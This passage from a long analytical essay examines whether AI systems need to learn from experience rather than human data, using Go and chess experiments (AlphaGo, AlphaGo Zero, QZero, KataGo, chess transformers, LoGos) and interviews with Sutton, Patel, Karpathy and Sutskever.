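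The reward model in Karpathy's example, like AlphaGo's value network, is a learned estimate of how good an unfinished position is. But the reward model learns from people's opinions, while the value network learns from the results of games. If AlphaGo Zero's network overrates a kind of position, the program steers towards it and loses, and training on those losses lowers the estimate. Game results never correct Karpathy's reward model. A system can therefore have learned value estimates and still fail if they aren't corrected by outcomes.

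Karpathy also explains that RLHF still helps chatbots because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but could pick the best of several. A model trained on such choices can therefore write better poems than its judges can. Premise 2 is too strong here as well, because the model is limited by the quality people can recognise, which may be well above what they can produce.

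How much this helps depends on what people are judging. Almost anyone who knows the rules of Go can learn to count a finished board, but unfinished positions are much harder to judge, and raters asked to compare them might well have rated move 37 poorly. A proof is easier to judge because a computer can check every step, even if no human would have thought of the idea.

In 2024 Karpathy wrote that nobody had convincingly demonstrated large-scale reinforcement learning with real rewards for language models in an open domain. By October 2025, in a post that MarketNews reprinted, he wrote that leading laboratories used reinforcement learning "pervasively". The tasks he cited as lacking an objective reward, such as summarising an article or telling a joke, are still hard to score automatically.

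### Getting the first successes

Patel's main reply to Sutton is that, even if a system needs to learn from real outcomes, starting with trial and error instead of human text usually gives it nothing to learn from.

Suppose a problem has ten stages, and a checker accepts the answer only if every stage is right. A system that gets each stage right one time in ten will solve the problem once in 10 billion attempts. If training on human text lets it get each stage right half the time, it will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning can make successful attempts more likely, but only after some have occurred. Self-play in Go avoids this difficulty because one side wins every game, however badly both play.

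Patel called the knowledge from human text a "prior", a starting belief that experience can correct. Sutton rejected the term, saying that prior knowledge requires some truth for it to be about. This objection applies to pretraining by itself. Once developers add a reward for correct answers, the model's starting beliefs have something to be right or wrong about. Sutton said in the interview that a reinforcement learning system can use knowledge provided by people because it can check that knowledge against reward.

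Sutton also argues from history. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that AI methods that rely on human knowledge eventually lose to methods that make better use of growing computing power. He told Patel that starting with human knowledge need not be harmful in principle but "has always turned out to be bad" in practice. He speculated that researchers become attached to the human knowledge and neglect the learning. This pattern is a reason to expect text-trained models to lose eventually, but it does not show which problems they will fail to solve first.

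Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), accepts that a method which learns everything from scratch will probably win in the end. But he borrows an analogy from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and compares human data to fossil fuels, which industrial society needed to get from water wheels to solar panels. Patel points out that AlphaGo was already superhuman even though it had learned from human games. He also argues that imitation is a kind of reinforcement learning in which each attempt lasts one token and the reward is the accuracy of the prediction. This argument is less convincing because it leaves out the consequences of actions, which matter most to Sutton.

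Karpathy answered Sutton that animals do not start from scratch either, because evolution has prepared them. Developers cannot rerun evolution, so they pretrain models on internet text, which Karpathy called "our crappy evolution".

Sutton's position in 2026 was milder than the interview with Patel suggests. In Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he told two investors that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Javed, Sutton's former student, said that any amount of pretraining was fine and that the real disagreement was about developers freezing the weights afterwards, which stops the model from learning. By this account, Sutton does not think a system must start without human data.

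### Why Sutton exempts mathematics

Patel asked Sutton why a model that had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad did not have a goal. Sutton replied that mathematics differs from the physical world, where a system has to learn what its actions will cause. In mathematics, he said, working out the consequences of assumptions is a matter of computation, and a system can have the goal of finding a proof.

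Sutton gave a fuller reason in the Sequoia conversation. In Go, the program knows exactly how each move changes the board. In mathematics, it knows the permitted operations, and Lean, a language and checker for formal proofs, shows what remains to be proved after each step. Sutton said AI cannot yet learn for itself how the world responds and then plan with that knowledge. This was too strong, as he partly acknowledged, because MuZero had done both. Javed narrowed the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions, such as thinking of a trip as a flight between two cities instead of as millions of small movements.

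Sutton's exemption covers mathematics because the rules are known and a computer can check the result. The same is true of many programming tasks and of Go itself, so the exemption removes a large part of the general claim. His objection about goals and ground truth therefore applies to problems that lack known rules and a clear test, whether or not they are as hard as Go. The famous open problems that AI has solved are mostly in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which the exemption covers.

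Sutton made nearly the same distinction in a 2026 speech. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he described discovery as producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. He said ordinary generative AI produces variations but cannot tell which are good, so a valuable new idea "flickers away and is lost". The systems he thinks are capable of true discovery include AlphaGo, AlphaProof and Claude Code, a programming tool built on a language model. His list thus includes a system that began with human text and became capable of discovery when its developers added a way to test its work.

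Patel and Sutton may also have had different problems in mind. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* observed that Patel was talking about science, mathematics and engineering, while Sutton's model of intelligence was the human infant. Sutton told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. A squirrel has to learn how branches bend and where food is, without a rulebook or proof checker. Even if Sutton is right about that kind of learning, a language model could still prove hard theorems.

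The exemption doesn't affect premise 4. A system trying to find a proof may still get only one verdict on a very long attempt, and it then has to work out which steps led to that verdict.

### What value estimates add

Patel asked Sutton how anyone can work for ten years towards selling a company when the reward comes only at the end. Sutton's answer was temporal-difference learning, the method behind TD-Gammon. It uses a value function to estimate the chance of eventual success, and changes in that estimate provide feedback before the outcome is known. A chess player who captures a piece becomes more confident of winning, and this increase in confidence immediately reinforces the move. Likewise, if a founder's estimated chance of success rises from 5% to 8% when a large customer signs, the founder can learn from that rise the same day.

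Sutton cited AlphaZero as a program that learned by this method, but AlphaZero trained its value estimates on the final results of games. Its search used those estimates to give feedback on every move, so the example still supports his broader point.

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, gave a similar account in Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. In the simplest reinforcement learning, he said, the model learns nothing until it finishes an answer, and the answer's score then becomes the training signal for every step. He believed that R1 and o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, had learned this way. With a value function, a model that gives up on an approach after a thousand steps could learn immediately that choosing it was a mistake.

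Sutskever said that value functions did not yet play a prominent role, but he fully expected developers to use them. However, he told Patel that "anything you can do with a value function, you can do without," only more slowly.

In the ten-stage problem, a system that gets each stage right one time in ten needs about 10 billion complete attempts if it learns only whether the final answer was right. If it can recognise when it has completed a stage correctly and continue from there, it needs about ten tries per stage, or 100 in all. No developer could afford the computation that the first method needs on a long problem, so a system that learns that way may never solve one in practice.

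A better starting model narrows the gap. If training on human text lets the system get each stage right half the time, it needs about 1,000 complete attempts without value estimates and about 20 tries at single stages with them, and both are feasible. Human text and value estimates are therefore partial substitutes, and value estimates matter most on problems where the model's first guesses are poor. This case is simplified, since real problems rarely divide into clean stages and a system's estimates of its progress are often wrong.

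A model may also have difficulty learning accurate value estimates for written reasoning. Patel, citing DeepSeek's paper on R1, said there are so many possible lines of reasoning that it may be hard to learn what a partial one is worth. A model can also start with a wrong idea, go back and still reach the right answer. Sutskever replied that this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". He gave no experimental evidence, so the disagreement still has to be settled by experiment.

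A language model may also evaluate a partial solution in words rather than numbers, as when it writes that an approach is not working and tries another. Patel suggested to Sutskever that a language model judging another model's work could also count as a value function. If these judgements count as value estimates, the premise that hard problems require such estimates is easier to accept, but it no longer favours AlphaGo's method over a language model's. It would favour AlphaGo's method only if the system had to learn explicit estimates, as AlphaGo did.

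Sutskever thought that evolution may have built a value function into people. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever said that pretraining might give a model something equivalent, though this was not obvious to him. He thought a more fundamental problem was that models are far worse than people at applying what they learn on one task to others.

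### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton have each founded a company to pursue these ideas. Silver's, the London-based Ineffable Intelligence, launched in April 2026 with $1.1 billion in initial funding, the largest such investment ever in Europe. Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026) reports that the company is building a "superlearner" that would discover knowledge and skills without relying on human data. Huang and Lin, two of its investors, summarise the approach as having "no pre-training" in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. That approach goes further than Silver's essay with Sutton, in which one of the main examples of learning from experience began with 100,000 human proofs.

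Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in Toronto in July 2026. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that the lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts of power. The lab is named after OaK, a design Sutton presented the year before. According to galtay, an OaK agent learns a policy and a value function for its overall reward. It also sets itself smaller problems, learns a separate value function for each one, and learns to predict the results of its actions so that it can plan.

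The design depends on a network that can keep learning without overwriting what it already knows, which current networks do badly. Sutton proposes giving each weight its own learning speed, so that most of the network changes very little after any one experience. He also proposes continually adding new units with random weights to give the system new possibilities to try.

Neither company is known to have produced a technical result that tests the claim. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*, reported in September on the company's new staff, funding and computing deal with Google, but did not mention any experiments or systems. Sutton told Sequoia that he hoped to have much better continual learning "in the next couple years". Javed expects the new methods to perform worse than existing ones at first, which he thinks is why large laboratories with products to sell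 have not pursued them.

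## Experiments in Go: human games compared with self-play

DeepMind's papers on AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero compare human games with self-play, and two projects from 2026 add more results. Most of these experiments changed more than one thing at once, which limits what we can conclude from them about the five claims.

### Removing parts of AlphaGo

AlphaGo's ratings without its value network or its playouts come from a larger set of tests, in which Silver and colleagues also replaced the policy network with a much simpler policy based on small patterns of stones. The Elo ratings were:

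| How the search judged positions | With the policy network | With the simple policy |
|---|---|---|
| Value network and playouts | 2,890 | 2,077 |
| Playouts only | 2,416 | 1,457 |
| Value network only | 2,177 | 1,655 |

Replacing the policy network lowered the rating most, by 813 points, compared with 713 for removing the playouts and 474 for removing the value network. The choice of policy also affected whether playouts or the value network worked better for judging positions. With the policy network, the version that used only playouts won 61% of its games against the version that used only the value network. With the simple policy, the value-network version won 78%, but over so few games that the true figure could be anywhere from 45% to 94%.

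All the versions had five seconds per move but used the hardware differently. Playouts ran on ordinary processors, so removing the value network freed six of the machine's eight graphics processors (GPUs) for the policy network. This may explain why the program was stronger with playouts alone than with the value network alone, even though the value network predicted the winner from single positions in expert games more accurately than the average of 100 quick playouts.

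The tests support a weaker version of the claim that a system must learn value estimates, namely that learning them saves computing power. When Silver and colleagues ran the complete program on 280 GPUs instead of 8, it gained 278 Elo points. The value network added 474 points, so it helped more than using 35 times as many GPUs.

The stronger reading, that Go requires learned value estimates, is harder to test. Without the value network, AlphaGo still won 98% of its games against Crazy Stone, the best earlier program, but its rating was almost 500 points below Fan Hui's 2,908. Silver and colleagues did not report how much this version would improve with more hardware.

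These tests cannot show how well AlphaGo would have played without human data. The quick playout policy was trained on 8 million positions from human games, and the policies that generated the value network's training games were first trained to imitate human players.

### Human games as training data for AlphaGo

When Silver and colleagues trained the value network on human games, it memorised the results. It did much better when they trained it on self-play games. The main problem was that there were too few human games, so the result is not strong evidence against training on human data.

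The human and self-play collections had almost the same number of positions, about 29 million and 30 million. But the human positions came from only 160,000 games, so about 180 positions came from each game and shared its result. Each self-play position came from a different game. Taking one position from each of 30 million human games might have worked too, but DeepMind had far fewer human games.

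A later experiment showed that a network could learn from the human games without memorising them. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues trained a single network on the same collection to predict both moves and winners, and gave errors about the winner a hundredth of the usual weight. The network's error in predicting winners was 0.177 on the training games and 0.185 on new ones. In 2016 the errors had been 0.19 and 0.37, so the large gap between training games and new ones had almost disappeared. The absolute numbers may not be comparable, because Silver and colleagues put the later errors on a scale from 0 to 1 and did not state the scale of the 2016 figures.

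Another comparison from 2016 is better evidence about the quality of the data. The value network did better when trained on games from the self-play policy than on games from the policy that imitated humans. A computer generated both sets of games, so the self-play games probably helped more because the self-play policy played better.

The reverse was true for suggesting moves. The search played better with the imitating policy, even though that policy was the weaker player on its own. Silver and colleagues gave no figures for how much either choice affected the search's play.

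A policy network that plays better on its own can still make the search worse if it is slow. Silver and colleagues tested a larger policy network that averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board. It won 69% of games against AlphaGo's usual policy network when neither used search. When used in the search, it won only 5%, because each prediction took 55 milliseconds instead of 5.

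The imitator and the self-play policy had the same network design, so speed cannot explain why the imitator was better. Silver and colleagues' explanation, that people consider a wider variety of good moves, is more plausible. But a policy can also learn variety without human games. AlphaGo Zero trained its policy to match how the search divided its visits among moves, which gives some probability to several good moves at once.

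### The same network trained on two sources

The AlphaGo Zero paper contains the most direct comparison between human games and self-play. Silver and colleagues trained two identical networks for three days each, one by self-play and the other on the human games from 2016. They used both with search at 0.4 seconds per move, and also tested the networks' predictions on a separate collection of professional games.

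| | Human games, 3 days | Self-play, 3 days | Self-play, larger network, 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

On this scale, a network that predicted even odds for every position would have an error of 0.25. The self-taught network had trained on no human games, but it predicted the winners of professional games better than the one trained on them. The paper's table of results shows this, though one sentence in the paper states the opposite.

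The player trained on human games was stronger at first. The self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours, and after 36 hours it passed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. By the end, the self-taught player was much stronger than the one trained on human games, even though it was worse at predicting professional moves. This supports the objection that imitation is the wrong training objective, because a network can improve at either matching people's moves or winning without improving at the other.

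AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much human knowledge of Go through self-play. After three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours its games showed the basics of keeping groups alive and controlling territory. It found several standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that were previously unknown. Unlike human beginners, who learn early about capturing sequences called ladders, it understood them only late in training.

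Although the two networks had the same design, their training differed in several ways besides the source of the games.

- The self-taught network had 4.9 million games to learn from, about 30 times as many as the other network.
- The human games came from strong amateurs, and 35% of them gave one player a head start. Training on professional games might have produced a stronger imitator.
- Self-play took far more computing power. With 1,600 simulations per move and about 150 moves per game, it needed more than a trillion simulations. The human games were already there to download.
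- The network trained on human games saw only the one move that the person chose. The self-taught network saw how the search had divided its visits among all the moves.
- The self-taught network gave errors about the winner their full weight. The other gave them a hundredth of that weight to avoid memorisation, which may have made it worse at predicting winners.

Silver and colleagues concluded that learning without human games takes "just a few more hours to train". That is true of the training time, but it excludes the computing power needed for self-play.

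Jang told Dwarkesh Patel that the search's full set of probabilities contains far more information than a single chosen move. He suggested measuring how much this matters by retraining a network on only the moves the search chose. Another useful test would train one network on 160,000 human games and another on as many self-play games. Without such controls, the experiment shows only that AlphaGo Zero's whole method beat imitation of this collection. It leaves open whether any imitator of human games could have caught up, and how much of the advantage came from learning by experience rather than from having more data.

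### Starting with human games and continuing with self-play

The new network design alone could explain much of AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the version that beat Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same 2 million self-play games. Replacing the old type of network with a newer one from image recognition added more than 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks added about another 600. A player with a 600-point lead wins about 97% of games, so either change alone could have produced a very one-sided match.

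AlphaGo Master allows a better test of the effect of human data because it used the same network design, search and self-play algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but began its training with human games. In January 2017 it won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals. This is strong evidence against the claim that a system must begin without human data to become superhuman.

Starting from human games may still have held Master back. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11 and was rated 5,185 to Master's 4,858. But Master also kept the older program's hand-made board features and playouts, and Silver and colleagues did not say how long they trained it. The gap could therefore come from the human games, the features, the playouts or a possible difference in training time.

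We can therefore learn more from the experiments with human games about imitation alone than about imitation followed by self-play. A program that only imitated human games lost clearly to one trained by self-play. A program that began with imitation and then improved through self-play was superhuman, and its rating was within a few hundred Elo points of the program that began with random moves.

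### Learning Go without tree search

Every version of AlphaGo Zero's method used tree search in training, so these comparisons cannot separate the value of experience from the value of search. During play, search also raised the 40-day network's rating by more than 2,000 points. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) removed search from both training and play. Their program, QZero, started with random weights and no human games. Its one network gives a Q-value to each of the 361 points on the board and to passing. A Q-value is the network's prediction of how the game will turn out if the player makes that move.

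QZero learned by comparing each Q-value with the values of the opponent's possible replies. The target for playing move *a* in position *s* was

r − Σ π(a′|s′) [Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]

- *r* is the reward, which is zero until the game ends.
- *s′* is the position after the move, when the opponent is to play, and *a′* stands for each possible reply.
- *π(a′|s′)* is the probability that the program would choose that reply.
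- *α* sets the size of a bonus for keeping several moves in use, which encourages the program to explore.

The sum has a minus sign before it because a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player who just moved. The program also used the Q-values to choose its moves, making higher-valued moves more likely. Liu and Wang set *α* to 0.081, so if one move's value was 0.081 higher than another's, it was about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

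This is a form of learning from later estimates, as in TD-Gammon. In experience replay, the program stored past moves, eventually about 150 million, and trained on random samples of them. It could then keep learning from old games after its play had changed.

In three initial attempts, the network ended up giving the same value to every move and never recovered, because it was learning from its own meaningless estimates. Liu and Wang then trained it for a while on the final results of games before letting it learn from later estimates. All three attempts with this change succeeded. Value estimates can improve one another, but here the network first had to learn from real outcomes.

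QZero trained for five months on seven consumer GPUs. It used six to train the network and one to play games, which took little compute to produce. AlphaZero, which generated its games with search, used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play them and 64 to train the network.

After this training, QZero reached the rank of 5 dan, a strong amateur level, on an online Go platform. Liu and Wang estimate its Elo rating at 2,000 to 2,100 and that of top professionals at about 3,600 to 3,800. QZero was still improving steadily when they tested it.

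QZero's developers call it "comparable to AlphaGo", by which they mean AlphaGo without search, which they rate at about 2,200. That figure appears to be wrong. In Silver and colleagues' table, the policy network without search is rated 1,517, and the version rated 2,177 used search but no playouts. QZero may therefore be considerably stronger than AlphaGo's policy network alone, although its rating was estimated from online games against people and may not be comparable to one from a tournament between programs. It is far weaker than the complete AlphaGo.

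The experiment shows that a program can learn to play Go well without tree search or human games, but not that such a program can become superhuman. Liu and Wang had enough hardware for only one long run, and they changed its settings often during the first two months. They leave open whether search or direct learning makes better use of the same computing power.

QZero's network learns only value estimates, so it also gives no evidence against the need for them. The closest example in Go of learning without value estimates is the first round of self-play in the 2016 AlphaGo, which trained a policy using only the results of games. That policy had already learned from human games, and Silver and colleagues did not continue the self-play training long enough to find its limit.

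Liu and Wang's reward also differed from AlphaGo's. They wanted the program to keep competing after the winner was clear, so they made a win by half a point worth about 5.4 and a win by 99.5 points worth about 9. The program's value estimates therefore combine the chance of winning with the margin.

### KataGo and cheaper self-play

Training a strong Go program through self-play takes much less computing power than it did in AlphaGo Zero's time. Jang credits KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, with a 40-fold reduction in the computing power needed to do this from scratch. KataGo's network combines information from distant parts of the board, which helps it connect separate battles. It also learns to predict additional things about each game and trains on boards of several sizes.

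According to KataGo's documentation, one of its early training runs produced a program in 19 days that was slightly stronger than a well-known one from Facebook. With the same amount of search per move, it was also about as strong as some versions of Leela Zero (an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero) that used networks twice as deep.

These results weaken the practical case for training on human games, since part of the computation AlphaGo Zero needed was due to an inefficient method rather than to starting without human games. But the KataGo experiments changed many things at once and did not compare self-play with human data, so they do not show which source leads to stronger play in the end.

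In his own project, Jang tested how much AI coding tools could reduce the cost of building a strong Go program. He explains in *AutoGo*, his published code, that he asked Anthropic's Claude to run the experiments and gave it feedback on the results. He received about $10,000 from the computing company Prime Intellect, spent roughly $4,000 on early research and $3,000 on the final training run, and kept some of the rest to run the program online. His best model won 77% of its games against a recent version of KataGo.

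Jang told Patel that he had trained the online program against KataGo, a fixed opponent, and rewarded it for winning. The program was therefore not a low-cost repetition of AlphaGo Zero. On the AutoGo website he describes the network as "trained from self-play", but at the time of the interview he was still checking whether his method worked from scratch.

Training against KataGo gave Jang a strong opponent from the start, which DeepMind never had. It also makes the 77% figure hard to interpret, because a program rewarded for beating one opponent can learn that opponent's weaknesses, and KataGo has some serious ones. Games against other strong programs would be a better test of the general strength of Jang's program.

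KataGo learned through self-play, so Jang's program relied on knowledge another system had already acquired rather than on human games, as the first AlphaGo did. Jang recommends starting from existing games, whether played by people or by a program, because search is of little use until the value estimates are reasonably accurate. Another shortcut he found is to train first on a 9-by-9 board, which helps a program learn to judge finished and nearly finished positions. Much of that ability carries over to the full board.

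Jang also tested whether the training positions had to come from the program's current games. He took random positions from stored games, searched each one again with the latest network, and trained the network on the new results. This worked moderately well for positions the program might plausibly reach, but training on positions it would never reach was wasted. A system can therefore learn from games it did not play if something better than its current policy, here a new search, supplies the correction.

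He began the project hoping that faster hardware and larger-scale training would make KataGo's special techniques unnecessary. Some of them proved unnecessary when he trained against KataGo itself, but he told Patel that he had not yet built a strong program through scale alone.

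## Chess and Go programs trained by imitation, and language models at the board

Researchers have tested how well a program can learn chess by imitation, using far more data than DeepMind had for Go and a better source to imitate. The website Lichess publishes enormous numbers of its users' games, and a chess engine can score any position in them.

### Copying Stockfish's judgement

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to play chess without tree search. They took 10 million games that people played on Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single computer about 24 years.

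The largest model had 270 million parameters. Given a position and a move, it learned to predict which of 128 equal ranges between 0% and 100% contained Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. To play, it scored each legal move and chose the best, without considering the opponent's replies. It reached a rating of 2,895 against people in fast games on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorization cannot explain this, since almost every game soon reaches a position not in the training data.

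The imitation-trained model was still weaker than the program it imitated. Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament that also included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's method.

| Program | Tree search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's scores | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1,992 | 82.0% |
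| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

With a rating gap of 412 points, Stockfish would score about 91% against the transformer. The transformer's Lichess rating was much lower against other programs (2,299) than against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons: people resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

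Some of its weaknesses came from judging each position in isolation. It had no record of earlier positions, so it risked draws by repetition. When it was winning easily, several moves tied for the top score, and it sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose the move once the five best all scored above 99%, so its games involved some search.

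The experiment by Ruoss and colleagues shows that a network can copy value estimates, including much of what a search adds to them. But the people on Lichess supplied only the positions, so the experiment does not show that a network can get such estimates from human games. Stockfish supplied the scores, about 1,500 per game, whereas a game record contains only one result. Ruoss and colleagues say their method needs a strong engine and is unlikely to do much better than that engine.

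Stockfish's evaluation network, unlike AlphaZero's, was trained on the scores of an earlier Stockfish, which used rules of thumb written by people. In chess, then, good value estimates can come from human knowledge improved by search, as well as from self-play.

Ruoss and colleagues also compared learning Stockfish's scores with learning only its preferred move. Small models trained on the scores solved 83.3% of a set of puzzles, and those trained on the preferred moves solved 65.7%. But the models trained on scores had about 29 times as many training examples, and a further test with equal amounts of data suggested that this accounted for most of the difference. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for the benefit of learning value estimates.

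Self-play can also produce a network that plays at grandmaster level without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, a Leela network that plays at this level using only its move probabilities. It won all five games against a person rated above 2,100. Both networks learned from search during training, so they are evidence that a network can play well without searching during a game, but not that it could have become strong without search.

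### Playing better than the people in the data

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model can learn from human games alone. The researchers trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the text of Lichess games, one character at a time. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. The researchers did not give the models the rules or a view of the board. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish at three of its weaker settings, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

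The first two models reached a rating of about 1,500, well above that of any player whose games they had learned from. The third did not exceed its limit.

The improvement depended on temperature, a setting that determines how random a model's choices are. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts a person would. Near 0, it almost always plays the move with the highest predicted probability.

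Suppose a position has one good move, which each player finds 40% of the time. The rest of the time they make one of six different mistakes, each with a probability of 10%. A model that has learned these frequencies and plays at a temperature of 1 also plays the good move 40% of the time. At a temperature near 0, it plays the good move every time, because no single mistake is as common. A low temperature also helps when players know different things. If one player understands endings, another understands openings, and each guesses elsewhere, the guesses are spread over many moves, so the most common move in each phase is the one chosen by the player who understands it.

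Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting where every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, a model can outperform the best player it imitates only if the temperature is lowered. At a temperature of 1, the model's play is the average of all the players', which cannot be better than the best player's.

In real games, the lower temperature raised the first model's rate of finding Stockfish's top move from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This would be expected if the model was mostly avoiding occasional blunders.

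The vote fails when players make the same mistake. If 60% of them play the same bad move, that move becomes the most likely one, and lowering the temperature cuts the model's chance of finding the good move from 40% to zero. Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed to improve because the players it learned from made less varied mistakes. In positions common enough to compare, mostly openings, the moves of players rated up to 1,500 varied less than those of weaker players.

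Voting also cannot select a move that hardly anyone proposes, such as AlphaGo's move 37. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can surpass the experts it learns from: removing their errors, which it calls "skill denoising", selecting the right expert for each question, and generalising to questions that no expert could answer. Abreu and colleagues studied all three with simulated experts and found that varied training data helps. The chess experiment is evidence only for skill denoising, so it shows that a model can outplay the people it imitates, but not that imitation can lead to superhuman play.

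### General language models playing chess

The models in both experiments were trained only on chess. General language models are trained on text about many subjects, including chess, and the older ones played it better than one might expect. Ruoss and colleagues measured a rating of 1,755 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 model, against programs on Lichess.

In August 2025, Google and the data science site Kaggle began Game Arena, a public competition between language models. Chessdom reports that OpenAI's o3 won the opening chess exhibition, beating xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none in the final. Chessdom also reports that each pair of models played at least 40 games for the full ranking, using only text, with no tools and no check that a move was legal.

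Illegal moves decided many of these games. In the talk *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making*, Murphy (April 2026) said that illegal moves caused 78% of the losses of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a separate test, 84% of that model's chess moves were legal. If one illegal move forfeits the game and the errors are independent, a player with that rate of legal moves would get through 40 moves in about one game in a thousand.

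Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top chess ratings in Game Arena on 2 February 2026, and *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported a significant improvement over the Gemini 2.5 generation. But that ranking only compares language models with one another. *ChessArena* (2026), first released in September 2025, tested 13 language models in more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates human amateurs, and some lost to a player that chose its moves at random.

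Part of language models' difficulty with chess may be keeping track of the board. *ChessBench* (July 2026) reports that giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised the share of its moves that were legal from 8% to 73%. This is weak evidence, because the document is a summary credited to Claude itself. None of these results covers the leading models of December 2026, so they do not show how well those models play.

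A language model can play chess far better with an engine's network inside it. Princeton researchers released Queen, a chess model with 4 billion parameters, on 2 October 2026. It combines a network from Leela Chess Zero, which processes the board position, with a small language model that turns the network's output into a move and an explanation. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) gives ratings of 2,987 for the Leela network and 2,697 for Queen. With the network removed, the language model was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. This shows that Queen's strength came from a network trained by self-play, though it does not measure how well a language model could learn chess without such a network.

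### A language model trained to play Go

In Go, general language models were weaker still. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several models from early 2025 on 1,000 positions, counting a move as correct if KataGo, the self-play engine, suggested it as a candidate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 34.3%. A network trained to imitate human beginners scored 67.4%.

Ma and colleagues then trained their own model, LoGos. They first fine-tuned an open model on 10 million positions analysed by KataGo and 100,000 human commentaries, mixed with worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems. They then used reinforcement learning, with the model reasoning in words, choosing a move and stating its chance of winning. KataGo's analysis determined the reward, which was highest for KataGo's top move and fell slightly if the model's stated chance was inaccurate.

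LoGos scored 88.6%, just above the 87.8% of a network that imitates top amateurs and professionals. Ma and colleagues call this professional-level. However, the test is lenient, because KataGo could list up to ten candidate moves and imitating a beginner scores only about 20 percentage points lower than imitating a professional.

Professional players are also some way below KataGo's level. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, but with a two-stone head start, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, while Shin had five hours for the deciding game. Commentators had still expected Shin to lose.

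LoGos learned to judge Go moves from KataGo in both stages of training. When Ma and colleagues skipped the first stage and began with reinforcement learning, the models never reached the beginner's score, even though KataGo still supplied the rewards. When they kept the first stage but gave the model only KataGo's preferred moves, without its analysis of the alternatives, the score stayed below 50%. LoGos therefore shows that a language model can learn to judge moves from a self-play program, much as the chess transformer learned from Stockfish, but it is not evidence that human writing about Go is enough.

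LoGos also lost accuracy as games grew longer, because it had to work out the position from a list of moves. Giving it a 19-by-19 grid of the current stones largely solved this. In a sample, strong amateurs approved 96.5% of its moves but only about 56% of its explanations.

Chen, Deng and Paullada examined this weakness in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (October 2026). They fine-tuned the smaller version of LoGos further and tested whether it could recognize atari, a threat to capture stones on the next turn. They built 1,000 pairs of positions that differed only in the placement of one stone, so that the same move was atari in one position but not the other. The model classified both correctly in 14.6% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. In most pairs, it labeled the move atari in both positions.

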